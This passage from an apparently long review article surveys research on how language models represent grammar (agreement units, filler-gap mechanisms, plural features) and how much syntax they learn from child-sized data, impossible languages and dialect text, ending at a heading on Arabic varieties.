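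The search learns the direction *a* by adjusting it, without changing the model, until the swap makes the model predict the verb that suits the other sentence. This is stronger evidence that the model uses a property than a probe provides, because the search learns to control the property and a probe only learns to read it. But the search can also find a direction that forces the right verb in its training sentences and means little in others.

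### Units that respond to grammatical errors

The broadest ablation test, in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025), covers all 67 sets of BLiMP. Its method comes from brain research, where scientists locate a region for faces by comparing its activity for faces and for other objects. For each set, the researchers compared the hidden states at the end of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and kept the 1% of numbers, or units, whose size differed most reliably between the two. In Mistral-7B, that is about 1,300 of 131,000 units. They studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, all but one of them base models.

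The search found many of the same units in different sentence pairs. When the team split each set of 1,000 pairs in half and searched each half separately, the two lists shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the type of error. When they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them ungrammatical, the lists shared about 1% of their units, roughly the overlap expected by chance.

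Next they identified the units using one half of BLiMP, set them to zero and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 when they zeroed random units. If these models normally score about 80%, as others do, they lost about a quarter of their margin over the 50% expected from guessing. The loss was 20.91 points in Gemma-3-4B and 12.72 in Mistral-7B, but roughly 4 to 5.5 in four other models. In DeepSeek-7B it was 0.76, less than the average loss from zeroing random units.

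The result also depends on how much the researchers remove and what they put in its place:

| Change to the units | Loss, most responsive units | Loss, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% set to zero | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 1% set to zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 5% set to zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |
| 1% set to the average value | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |

Removing a random 5% of units does nearly as much damage as removing the most responsive 5%, so only the smaller removals give good evidence of specialised units. The last row is also less favourable. In five of the models the average value is close to zero, so the two kinds of ablation should have nearly the same effect. Most of the extra damage from removing random units therefore probably comes from the other two models, GPT-2 and Gemma.

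Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relation across the 67 sets between how reliably units responded to an error and how much worse the model did without them. A unit may respond every time a sentence breaks a rule and still contribute little to the model's preference for the correct version.

The team also asked whether different types of error involve the same units. BLiMP covers three areas of agreement: determiners with nouns ("these books"), verbs with subjects, and words like "herself" with the noun they refer to. On average, tests in one of these areas shared 15% to 23% of their units with tests in the other two, but only 6% to 8% with tests outside agreement. Tests of quantifiers (words such as "every" and "most") shared few units with one another, as did tests of irregular forms, even though each seems a natural grammatical category. No unit was on all 67 lists in any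 model, so there is no sign of a general grammar component.

One of the team's controls weakens the evidence that different kinds of agreement share units. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but broke no rule, and searched for units that responded to the replacement. Of the agreement units, 13% were also in this group, which is close to the low end of the overlap between kinds of agreement. Some shared units may therefore respond to unexpected words. The team did not remove the shared units alone, which would have tested whether all three kinds of agreement depend on them.

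### When one route is blocked

Earlier work had found four attention heads in the smallest version of GPT-2 that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced these heads to attend to the wrong noun. For example, "The woman by the window is" could continue with "amused", which suits the woman, or "dusty", which suits the window. The researchers scored the model's preference between the two words on a scale where 1 matches its predictions after "The woman is" and 0 matches those after "The window is".

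The untouched model averaged 0.94. With all four heads fixed on the window, it averaged 0.72, which still clearly favored the woman. If the model had identified the subject using these heads alone, the score should have dropped below 0.5. It was also unclear whether these four heads mattered more than others. Four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of resampled comparisons, which is too often to rule out chance. On a second measure, based on all possible next words, this fell to 3.5%. The test used only 48 sentences, all with the same structure.

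In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained tiny models solely on agreement, using sentences with up to three other nouns between subject and verb. The models got more than 99% right, but blocking only the attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. These models had one head per layer, and the template gave no other clue to the subject's number. GPT-2 has many more heads and learned from ordinary text, which often repeats the same information. Timkey and Linzen suggest that it may have other ways to find the subject. If so, it may use grammatical information even when ablating it reduces accuracy only slightly.

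### Question words and gaps

In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" stands for the person the man liked, but it comes long before the place after "liked" where an object would normally go. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place the gap. A model that keeps track of the filler should expect the sentence to end after "liked". After "I know that the man liked", it should expect an object such as "him". Several constructions work this way:

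- questions: "Who did the man like?"
- relative clauses: "The boy who the man liked was late"
- clefts: "It was the boy that the man liked"
- topicalization: "Beans, I like"

Many theories of grammar hold that filler-gap constructions share an underlying structure. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether the constructions also share a structure inside Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used alignment search to learn a direction from six constructions, then swapped the model's activation along that direction in a seventh, which they had left out of the search. The swap could make the model predict a gap where the sentence had none.

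The direction worked significantly better on the unseen construction than on either of two controls. The first control was subject–verb agreement, which also links distant words but has no gap. The second contrasted verbs like "ran", which need no object, with verbs like "liked", which do. The model again had to choose between a full stop and "him", but this time the choice depended on the verb. The direction therefore did more than make a full stop more likely.

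The sharing was less even than a textbook rule would predict. Swaps worked better when both fillers were people ("who") or both were things ("what"), even within one construction, although English grammar treats the two alike here. Directions learned from common constructions tended to work on rare ones, which suggests that the model reuses what it learns from frequent examples. But directions learned from relative clauses, the most common of the seven constructions, transferred little to the others, and seven constructions are too few to establish a trend. Directions learned from short sentences also worked poorly in the middle of longer ones like "I know who the woman said the man liked", though the effect partly recovered at the second verb.

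In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Ryoma Kumon and Hitomi Yanaka used activation patching to trace how information gets from the filler to the verb in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers. Feed-forward steps in the early layers process the filler, three attention heads in the middle layers carry the information to the verb, and later feed-forward steps turn it into a prediction. The same heads mattered in all seven constructions. Recalling that Paris is the capital of France also requires linking distant words, but it produced a different pattern. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma models also had a shared mechanism, usually in earlier layers.

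The mechanism developed faster for embedded questions, like "I know who the man liked", than for pseudo-clefts, like "Who the man liked was Tom". Embedded questions are about 15 times as common in a sample of web text. Their patching scores were near their final level after 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. The scores for pseudo-clefts were still rising after 10,000 steps, but both constructions ended up with the same mechanism.

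Multiplying the three heads' outputs by up to 1.5 raised accuracy on most BLiMP tests of filler-gap sentences, except where accuracy was already near its maximum. This is good evidence that the heads help, because damaging a model rarely improves it. Accuracy also rose on agreement across intervening nouns and on several other tests, so the heads may carry information between distant words in general. Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched attention and feed-forward outputs separately and found a compatible pattern, in which filler-gap tests mostly involved attention units and agreement tests mostly involved feed-forward units.

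Kumon and Yanaka found no comparable mechanism for "any" and "ever" that was shared across contexts. These words can appear after "no", "only" and "if", in questions and in several other contexts. The heads and layers that mattered varied among the eight contexts tested. In sentences with "no", for example, some of the important attention came earlier than in the other contexts. The researchers attribute this variation to the words depending on both meaning and structure, in proportions that differ by context.

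### Can alignment search be trusted?

Kumon and Yanaka also ran alignment search on their filler-gap sentences and compared it with patching. Both methods showed strong effects on new sentences built from familiar words and templates. When the words and templates were also new, alignment search often failed, while patching gave much the same results. The trained direction had apparently learned features of its training sentences. Alignment search also made late layers look more important than patching did.

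This is a serious problem for studies that rely on alignment search alone, including the 2025 study by Boguraev and colleagues. Their test on unseen constructions helps somewhat, but the constructions shared vocabulary. The case for a shared filler-gap mechanism is stronger now that patching, which involves no training, has also found one.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) later answered the criticism more directly in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They learned a direction in one language and swapped it in another, using four models and fifteen languages. They studied verb agreement, gaps, and the choice between words like "he" and "she" after a name, though not every language has every construction.

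The team kept the sentences but changed the words the model had to choose between. If a direction controls grammatical number, it should also affect other verbs that agree with the subject, but not a choice between unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run" after "The man beside the car". For verb agreement and gaps, the directions mostly passed both tests, within a language and across languages. The team could not run the first test for "he" and "she" because too few languages have suitable alternative words.

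Directions learned in one language had clear effects in others, with larger effects between languages with similar grammar. This held for all three constructions at every position tested. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a similar pattern with units. In Gemma, Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 72% of their units for verb agreement, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Languages with similar grammar usually also share word fragments and have related vocabulary, so neither study can isolate the effect of grammar. But directions also transferred between languages with different scripts, where shared fragments cannot explain much.

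The paper concludes that the amount of training text in a language has little influence on transfer. Its figures support this for verb agreement and gaps but not for "he" and "she", where the correlation between the amount of text and transfer into a language was 0.77. The paper could test this in only one model and with at most thirteen languages per construction, so the question remains open.

### How a model marks the plural

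A swap along one direction shows that a model uses grammatical number, but not how the information gets from the subject to the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced this path step by step in the six-layer model Pythia-70M. They used sparse autoencoders to find features whose strength differed between sentences like "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". They then replaced a feature's value in one sentence with its value in the other and measured the effect on 367 pairs of verb forms, such as "is" and "are".

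Nearly all the features found on nouns were strong for plurals and weak for singulars. The model seems to mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, much as English does by adding "-s" to "dog". The table shows how far changing the most influential noun feature shifted the model's verb preference towards its preference in the other sentence, with 1 meaning a complete shift.

| Model | Plural subject made singular | Singular subject made plural |
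|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.46 | 0.69 |

In Pythia and Gemma, removing a plural mark worked better than adding one, as expected if a full plural needs several marks together. In Llama, adding one worked better, so the models may use the marks differently even though all three mostly mark plurals.

Pythia has several plural features. One is strongest on people, as in "teachers" and "villagers", another on objects such as "lamps" and "buckets", and a third on a mixture of words about art and religion. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders sometimes split one feature into several, so the true number may be smaller. In the larger models, a single plural feature dominated. Some of the information about whether the subject is plural goes straight from the subject to the last word before the verb, and some passes through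 the word after the subject.

The routes can interfere with each other. After a plural subject, Pythia adds a plural feature to every word of the clause that follows. In "The boys that the mother sees", the verb "sees" has to agree with "mother", but the feature from "boys" makes "see" more likely. Removing the feature just before the verb made the correct singular form more likely. The model was using grammatical information in the wrong place, which caused an error like those people make when a nearby noun distracts them.

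Some other features were reliably active on plural nouns, but changing them had no effect on the verb. Another made plural verbs much more likely when the researchers increased it, but its normal value did not track whether the subject of the upcoming verb was singular or plural. An intervention can therefore make a feature look important when the model does not ordinarily use it for that purpose. Researchers can guard against this mistake by checking a feature's normal values as well as the effect of changing them.

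### Do shared parts amount to a rule?

None of these mechanisms is as general as a textbook rule of agreement, which applies to every subject, whatever it means and however far away the verb is. Gap directions work better between two people than between a person and a thing, and Pythia marks plural people and plural objects with partly different features. But the mechanisms are much more general than lists of memorised word pairs, because the same heads serve seven constructions and a direction learned in one language can change a verb in another.

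Several features can still act together like a rule. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examines subject-verb agreement in six models, from GPT-2 to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. It describes a single axis along which shifting the hidden state switches the verb between singular and plural. Pythia's separate plural features could all have a component along such an axis. The steps that choose the verb would then need to respond only to that component, whether the noun referred to people or lamps.

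Small or inconsistent effects are harder to interpret. If a model has two routes to the same information, blocking one may barely affect performance while blocking both may reduce it greatly, so researchers need to test combinations before they call a part unimportant. Removing single units can also miss information that lies along a direction spread over thousands of them, which may be why DeepSeek's performance fell so little in Kryvosheieva and colleagues' test. That remains a guess until someone looks for such a direction in DeepSeek. For now, the ablation results are much stronger evidence for specialised grammar units in Gemma and Mistral than in language models generally.

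Boguraev and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how consistent an effect must be to count as a rule, in models or in people. Human speakers make agreement errors, and most theories of grammar allow exceptions. Some restrictions on gaps also seem to be matters of degree. English speakers reject "Who did Ann see Tom and?" because a question word normally can't be linked to a gap inside a pair joined by "and". Linguists call the parts of a sentence that block such links islands, and *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) uses alignment search to study how models block gaps in islands to varying degrees.

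Having several mechanisms for "any" and "ever" may even suit English grammar. Early theories used one logical property to explain all the contexts that allow these words, but later theories distinguish several kinds of context, partly because questions allow "any" but lack that property. A model with a single mechanism for every context might therefore have learned a rule that is simpler than the actual English one.

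## How much grammar can be learned from text alone, and is it more than memorised wording?

A mechanism found inside a trained model shows what the model learned, but not how much text it needed or which sentences it learned from. To find that out, researchers train new models on text they control. They remove a construction from the text and test whether the model learns it anyway, limit the text to what a child might hear, or change English into a language that no community speaks.

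These experiments help distinguish three accounts of what models learn. The statement "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes the question "Will the dog that can swim bark?", not "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Suppose neither question occurs in the training text.

- If the model has only stored word sequences, it will favour the question with more familiar fragments, so its choice will change when the words change.
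- If it has picked up a surface rule of thumb from short questions like "Can the dog swim?", such as moving the first helper verb to the front, it will consistently favour the wrong question.
- If it has learned the general rule, which moves the helper verb of the main clause, it will consistently favour the right question, whatever the words.

A single sentence cannot show whether a model has learned grammar or only memorised wording. A model that only stores wording could answer a question about "dog that swim" correctly because that fragment is rare.

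### Deleting a construction from the training text

A model cannot have memorised examples of a construction it has never seen. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, applied this idea to phrases like "these two fluffy dogs". English speakers put the demonstrative ("these") first, then the number, then the adjective. A survey of 576 languages found compatible orders in 82% of them. In these orders, when the modifiers are on the same side of the noun, the adjective is nearest to it and the demonstrative farthest away. People also prefer such orders in invented languages, even when they have practised only one modifier at a time.

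The researchers used a parser to find sentences in English Wikipedia text in which a noun had more than one of the three kinds of modifier, about 148,000 out of six million. They replaced each one with versions that kept a single modifier per noun, so "these two dogs" became "these dogs" and "two dogs". They trained models of three sizes on about 100 million tokens, five times each with different random starting values. They tested the models on 150 pairs like "these two dogs" and "two these dogs".

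The models gave the normal order the higher probability in 76% of pairs at the smallest size, 73% at the middle size and 70% at the largest. For demonstratives with numbers, the figures were 94%, 94% and 80%. These preferences cannot come from memorised examples of the full phrases, unless the parser missed many such examples.

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld tested whether word association could explain the models' choices. A model might put the word most closely tied to the noun next to it, such as "fluffy" rather than "two" or "these" next to "dogs". In the training text, adjectives did have the strongest ties to their nouns on average, and demonstratives the weakest. But the strength of these ties correctly predicted the models' choice in each pair only 52% to 54% of the time.

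The models could also have learned from phrases like "the two dogs", which stayed in the text because the filter did not count "the" and "a" as modifiers. A model that had learned that "these" occurs in much the same places as "the" could work out "these two dogs" from them. That would still go beyond memorised wording, but it would only require learning which words are interchangeable. It can't be the whole explanation, because "the fluffy dogs" should have helped in the same way with combinations of a demonstrative and an adjective, and the models did worst on those. People in the invented-language experiments typically do best on that combination, so models and people may arrive at similar orders for different reasons.

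### Child-sized amounts of text

Chomsky argued that children face the same difficulty as a model that has seen only short questions. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reasoning, which linguists call the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The speech a child hears is finite and fits many possible rules. "Can the dog swim?", for example, fits both the surface rule and the general one. The longer questions that would decide between them make up less than 0.1% of the sentences people address to children, by one count, and parents rarely explain which forms are wrong. Yet children reliably settle on the right rule, so the argument concludes that they must start with some knowledge of what grammars are like.

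Language models seem a good test of the argument because nobody builds rules of grammar into them. But most are trained on vastly more words than the 6 to 60 million a child hears by the age of five. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition held since 2023, researchers therefore train the best model they can on 10 million or 100 million words.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, collected the results. The best entry scored 81% on BLiMP's minimal pairs after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%. That entry learned partly by filling in missing words, as BERT does. A GPT-2 model trained only to predict the next word scored 75% with 100 million words. Llama-3-70B scores about 80%, so most of what BLiMP measures evidently does not take billions of words to learn.

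BLiMP mostly covers common patterns, however, and the argument from the poverty of the stimulus concerns rare ones. Yang and colleagues built a test for these, PoSH-Bench, with 4,500 minimal pairs in four areas:

- yes/no questions like the one about the dog
- islands, which rule out questions like "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- "herself" and "himself", as in "The boy said the girl likes herself", where "himself" would be wrong
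- "wanna", which can replace "want to" in "When do you want to laugh?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?"

They trained models on text that was about three quarters transcribed speech, including speech to children. From one version they removed all the direct evidence, meaning sentences that fit the correct rule but not a simpler alternative. In another they put these sentences back at their natural rate, about 0.2% of sentences for questions and 0.07% for words like "herself". For comparison, they trained an n-gram model, which counts sequences of up to five words.

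| Area | Transformer, 10 million words, no direct evidence | Transformer, 50 million words, no direct evidence | Transformer, 50 million words, with direct evidence | Five-word counts, 50 million words, no direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 76.2% | 61.4% |
| "Herself", "himself" | 52.8% | 65.1% | 62.1% | 43.1% |
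| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 75.2% | 74.6% |

Yang and colleagues stress that transformers beat the 50% expected by chance in all four areas after only 10 million words without direct evidence. But at that size a five-word model, which relies on word counts, averaged 60.4%, not far below the transformer's 63.6%, and it did better on questions. The good evidence that transformers learn more than wording comes from islands and from "herself", where the transformer led the five-word model by about 11 and 22 points at 50 million words.

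On questions, the transformers were neither consistently right nor consistently wrong, so they seem not to have learned either rule reliably. More text on the scale of what a child hears did not help, since the score was still 52% at 100 million words. The original GPT-2, which has the same design but learned from 40 gigabytes of web text, scored 79%. Models trained on next-word prediction can apparently learn to give mostly right answers, but only from far more text than a child hears.

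Putting the direct evidence back made no consistent difference. At least for islands and "herself", this counts against the idea that the patterns are hard because direct evidence is scarce. We can conclude little from the comparison for questions, because the models failed with and without the evidence.

Children do better by the age of six. In older studies that Yang and colleagues cite, children between about four and a half and six got 80% right on questions, and six-year-olds got 89% right on words like "herself". The transformer got only 73% right on words like these after training on 100 million words. The children had to speak or act out sentences, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

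Other tests measure whether models rely on surface rules. In one, models learn a classification task from examples that fit both a surface rule, such as "the" coming before "a", and a grammatical one, such as the main verb ending in "-ing". They are then tested on examples where the two rules give different answers. Bazin and colleagues report that most entries in the first BabyLM Challenge followed the surface rule, although the winner among models trained on 100 million words leaned slightly towards the grammatical one. In another experiment they review, models trained on speech to children did not follow the general rule when turning statements into questions.

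All these tests measure outputs. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) examined the internals of a GPT-2-sized model at 19 points during its training on the 100-million-word BabyLM text. They used alignment search to study gaps in ordinary questions, such as "What did the student read?", and in sentences with fronted objects, such as "The book, the student read". Fronted objects hardly ever occur in speech to children.

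For questions, a swap shifted the log odds of the next word by 0.8 after 1 million training tokens, about 3 after 10 million, more than 8 after roughly 50 million and 10.6 at the end of training. A direction learned from fronted objects shifted the log odds by 7.8 on questions, and one learned from questions shifted them by 6.2 on fronted objects. By the end of training, the two constructions therefore partly shared a mechanism, which memorised wording would not produce.

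It came late by human standards, since children show sensitivity to gaps at around 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that models of language learning need built-in linguistic biases. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one model, and alignment search can pick up accidental features of its training sentences. The comparison at 10 million tokens also puts the model at a disadvantage, because it had trained on that text only once, while BabyLM entries usually train on theirs several times.

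### When structure appears during training

A model may also rely on wording early in training and on structure later. In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) applied structural probes to models saved at many points in training. They measured how well distances between hidden states matched distances between speech sounds, between noun meanings in a dictionary-like network, and between words in a sentence tree.

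A model trained on recorded English speech learned the structure of sounds first, then part of the structure of word meanings, and then the tree structure of sentences. Each step took roughly ten times as much data as the one before. Children go through a broadly similar sequence, but the model needed about a billion words, counting repetitions, to learn the structure of sounds. A child hears about ten million words in the first year. The researchers estimate that such models need 100 to 10,000 times as much data as children.

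The middle stage, word meaning, is doubtful because the speech model's score for it was very low and models trained on music or background noise scored about as well. Most of that score probably reflects which words sound alike. The evidence for sentence trees is more convincing. The music and noise models mostly linked neighbouring words, while the hidden states of models trained on English speech matched the true trees better than they matched chains of neighbouring words. The team did not establish this order for text models, which never receive speech sounds.

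Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, compared how models learn verbs with how they learn grammatical agreement. They trained models on 10 million tokens each of speech to children, adult conversation, general British writing and Wikipedia. For example, in the verb test a model had to give "You can sit out here by me" a higher probability than the same sentence with "try" in place of "sit". The models learned verbs before agreement on all four kinds of text. After one pass through the speech to children, the model got nearly 80% of the verb pairs right but less than 60% of the agreement pairs.

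In a second experiment, the team shuffled the words of every training sentence, and the verb score for speech to children fell from 93% to 80%. A model can therefore pass much of the verb test by knowing which words occur together, so early success with verbs may partly come from stored associations. Agreement across a phrase, as in "The painter in front of the waiter enjoys", requires knowing which noun goes with the verb, which may be why it took longer to learn.

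### Languages that people supposedly cannot learn

If children are born with constraints on grammar, they should be unable to learn some imaginable languages, such as one whose rules depend on counting words. Chomsky and two colleagues claimed in the *New York Times* in 2023 that language models learn such languages as easily as human ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of it, with words shuffled, reversed or marked by position. The model learned ordinary English most efficiently, and the team took this as evidence that it shares some of the learning biases behind human languages.

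Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment in nine languages with six kinds of alteration, using 90 million tokens per language. One alteration reversed whole sentences, another swapped the first and third tokens, and a third placed a marker three tokens after each verb instead of directly after it. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of 54 comparisons, where chance would give about 27. In most comparisons, the learning curves for the real and altered languages almost coincided. Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder to learn, but reversing whole sentences made only two harder.

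Counting wins in this way ignores the size of each win. Ziv and colleagues also acknowledge that their training settings and their way of splitting text into tokens differed from Kallini's, but they argue that a real preference for human languages should appear despite such changes. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found the opposite for reversal, with a much higher prediction error on reversed text (1.81) than on natural text (0.83). However, it trained only one model per language, so chance may have contributed to the difference.

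Researchers also disagree about which languages make a fair test. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, point out that the languages GPT-2 found hardest in Kallini's study were random shuffles and one with a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length. Random shuffles have no word order to learn, and the other language amounts to many languages at once, so any learner would struggle. GPT-2 learned several of the remaining languages almost as easily as English. Leivada and colleagues object that Kallini's team ranked its languages from more to less impossible without a principled measure of impossibility.

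Reversed English is probably easy for models to learn because every word keeps its neighbours, so a next-word predictor can use much the same regularities. If so, next-word prediction does not explain why no human language works like reversed English. The models may still have learned more than memorised wording, because a model that learned to place a marker three tokens after every verb would have learned a rule, even if no human language uses it.

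### What models can say about innate knowledge

Supporters of innate knowledge can accept that grammar is learnable from enormous amounts of text. They claim that children converge on the same grammar from little evidence, and never seem to consider many other rules that would fit that evidence. A learner without innate biases should need far more data and should learn unnatural languages as readily as natural ones. Bowers and Mitchell argue that language models do both. The results on questions fit this view well, because transformers trained on a child-sized amount of text did not find the rule that most five-year-olds follow.

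Their opponents can reply that the argument depends on the claim that the speech children hear is too poor for any general-purpose learner. A single model with no built-in grammar would refute that claim if it learned the rules from such speech, and transformers have already learned part of the rules for islands and for "herself" from text without direct evidence. The failures are less decisive, because one kind of network may just learn slowly. Children also get help that text leaves out and that isn't knowledge of grammar, such as tone of voice, gestures and knowing what the speaker is looking at. Vision cannot be essential, however, since blind children learn language too.

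Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models neither refute nor confirm the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, though some researchers have said the models already refute it. No model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently matches people on tests of grammar, so the models have not refuted the argument. But the failure of current models does not prove that a general-purpose learner must fail.

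Even "child-sized" training can expose a model to more language than a child hears. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes a billion, while a child hears most sentences once. Researchers also disagree about what the text should contain. In the studies that Bazin and colleagues review, the share of transcribed speech ranges from none to all, with no consistent effect on scores. They take this as a sign that models learn differently from children, who learn from speech alone. This point is weaker than the others, because researchers disagree about how much children depend on being spoken to directly. The Tsimane of Bolivia, for example, seldom speak directly to young children.

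A more direct approach is to build a bias into a model and see whether it learns more like a child. Yang and colleagues tested three biases in models trained on 10 million words: training first on nested brackets, steering attention to follow sentence trees, and favouring recent words early in training. The trees improved scores most on general tests of grammar. On PoSH-Bench, they helped with questions and "herself" but not with islands. Combining the brackets with the preference for recent words improved scores on islands.

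In that experiment a parser supplied the trees, which no child receives. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, studied three designs that work out each sentence's structure without a parser, trained on about 100 million tokens of text. One of them beat ordinary transformers on minimal pairs. But when the team retrained any of the designs on the same text with different random starting values, the structures it assigned to sentences changed considerably. So a built-in preference for hierarchical structure was not enough to make these learners arrive at the same analysis. Such agreement between learners is a large part of what innate knowledge is supposed to explain in children.

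## Do models keep dialects apart internally?

Most tests of a model's grammar apply a single standard to every sentence, but to predict text well a model also has to track which variety of a language the text is in. Researchers have looked for this information in models' hidden states, and their results for English and Arabic seem to conflict. One probe distinguishes two varieties of English almost perfectly, but another assigns Arabic words to the correct one of 26 varieties at most a quarter of the time.

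### The same content in two varieties

Hidden states reflect what a text is about as well as how it is written. If the dialect texts were mostly about football and the standard ones mostly about tax, a probe could score well from topic alone. Researchers therefore use parallel texts, which express the same content in two or more varieties. They can train a probe to classify the variety, or cluster the hidden states without labels. They can also average the differences between the hidden states of the two versions, which gives a direction from one variety to the other. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) derives a dialect direction from paired texts in this way.

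Parallel texts still contain other clues to the dialect. A writer may spell "building" as "buildin'", and a probe could identify the dialect from the missing letter without any information about its grammar. The tokenizer also splits the two spellings differently, since "building" may be one token and "buildin'" three.

### African American English in nine models

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine models 1,200 problems in mathematics, programming, logic and planning, each written in both Standard American English and African American English. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 to 12 billion parameters. All had been further trained to follow instructions, so the results don't isolate what models learn from raw text.

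Yang trained a linear probe to identify a question's variety from the hidden state at the step where the model gives its answer. The probe was correct at least 99% of the time in every model, so the models still retained this information, even though the variety makes no difference to the right answer.

To check whether the probe relied on how the models split words into tokens, Yang fed the models the same problems letter by letter. The table shows the probe's accuracy for the smallest and largest model in each family.

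| Model | Usual tokens | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 99.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 8B | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 1B | 99.8% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 12B | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen 1.7B | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Qwen 8B | 100.0% | 97.5% |

Token boundaries therefore explain little of the probe's success, but much of it might still come from spelling, because "buildin'" is missing the "g" in "building" no matter how a model splits the word into tokens.

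### What a word list could do

Yang compares the probe with the 50% expected from guessing, which is a weak baseline because a guesser ignores the text. Suppose a dialect problem has 40 places where a typical dialect word, spelling or ending could appear, each with an independent 10% chance, and the standard version never contains any of these forms. The chance that a dialect problem contains none of them is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. A program that answers "dialect" whenever it finds one of these forms, and "standard" otherwise, would be right about 98.5% of the dialect problems and all of the standard ones, or about 99% overall, without using a language model.

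A better baseline is a simple classifier trained on the words or letter sequences of the same problems, like the surface baselines for grammar probes. If it scored 90%, the probe's extra nine points would suggest that the model had encoded information from context, but if it scored 99%, the probe would show only that the model had kept clues visible in the text. Yang doesn't report such a classifier, so the 99% doesn't show whether the models represent the dialect as a system or just its most visible words.

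The result does show that the model retains information from clues scattered across a whole problem, since the probe detects their combined effect in one hidden state at the end. Running the same probe on an untrained model would show how much of this depends on training.

### Dialect compared with typing noise

Yang also compared dialect with 11 other changes to a text: five kinds of typing noise, such as dropped letters or random capitals, and translation into six languages. Yang averaged the hidden states over each text and measured how similar the changed and original versions were at every layer. Similarity followed much the same pattern for all the changes. It was low at the input, high in the middle layers and lower again near the output. In the last layer, dialect texts were more similar to their standard versions than texts with 10 of the 11 other changes were to their originals.

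The effect on answers was the reverse. African American English lowered accuracy on the problems by an average of 3.09 percentage points, while noise and translation lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. The loss also occurs in stronger models. GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step, solved 91.1% of the standard problems and 88.0% of the dialect ones.

A small change in the hidden states can thus accompany a larger loss of accuracy. This may be because the similarity is averaged over all the words in a text, so misreading a single word could reverse a condition in a logic problem but barely change the average. Negation is a likely source of such errors. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) points out that a reader may take a negative at face value or as part of a double negative, depending on the dialect, and that people can struggle with this too. Random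 typos rarely create a second sensible reading. Yang's experiments don't test this explanation or show that the models answer worse because they have recognised the dialect.

Word splitting is probably not the main cause of the accuracy gap between the varieties. When the models processed text letter by letter, the gap widened in five models and narrowed in four.

### What dialect text does in training

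Yang also compared the gradients for pairs of texts in nine base models. A gradient is the change that training on a text would make to a model's internal numbers. A similarity of 1 means that both texts would change the model in the same direction, and 0 means that the two directions are unrelated.

| Text compared with a standard problem | Similarity of gradients |
|---|---|
| A different problem in Standard American English | 0.57 |
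| Same problem, 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| Same problem, random characters inserted (5%) | 0.47 |
| Same problem, 15% of characters dropped | 0.36 |
| Same problem in African American English | 0.35 |
| Same problem, random capitals | 0.34 |
| Same problem, alternating capitals | 0.29 |

Yang concludes that models find dialect text harder to learn from than unrelated standard text. The table supports only the narrower claim that different wording produces different gradients even when the content is the same. Capital letters change the gradients at least as much, without altering the content. The figure for different problems may also be high because the problems share set phrases, such as the instruction about following the order of steps that appears in all the planning problems.

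Surprisal is more direct evidence that models predict African American English less well. It was about 0.8 bits per token higher on average than for the standard version, so a typical token received a little over half the probability of a token in the standard version. The gap is unsurprising, because Deas and colleagues found African American English in well under 1% of training documents.

Yang also tested ten reward models, which score answers while developers train a chat model. Eight of the ten gave the same answers different average scores depending on the variety of English in the question. The favoured variety changed with the subject, with programming problems scoring higher in Standard American English and planning problems in African American English. This stage of training therefore does not consistently favour or penalise the dialect.

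### Twenty-six varieties of Arabic

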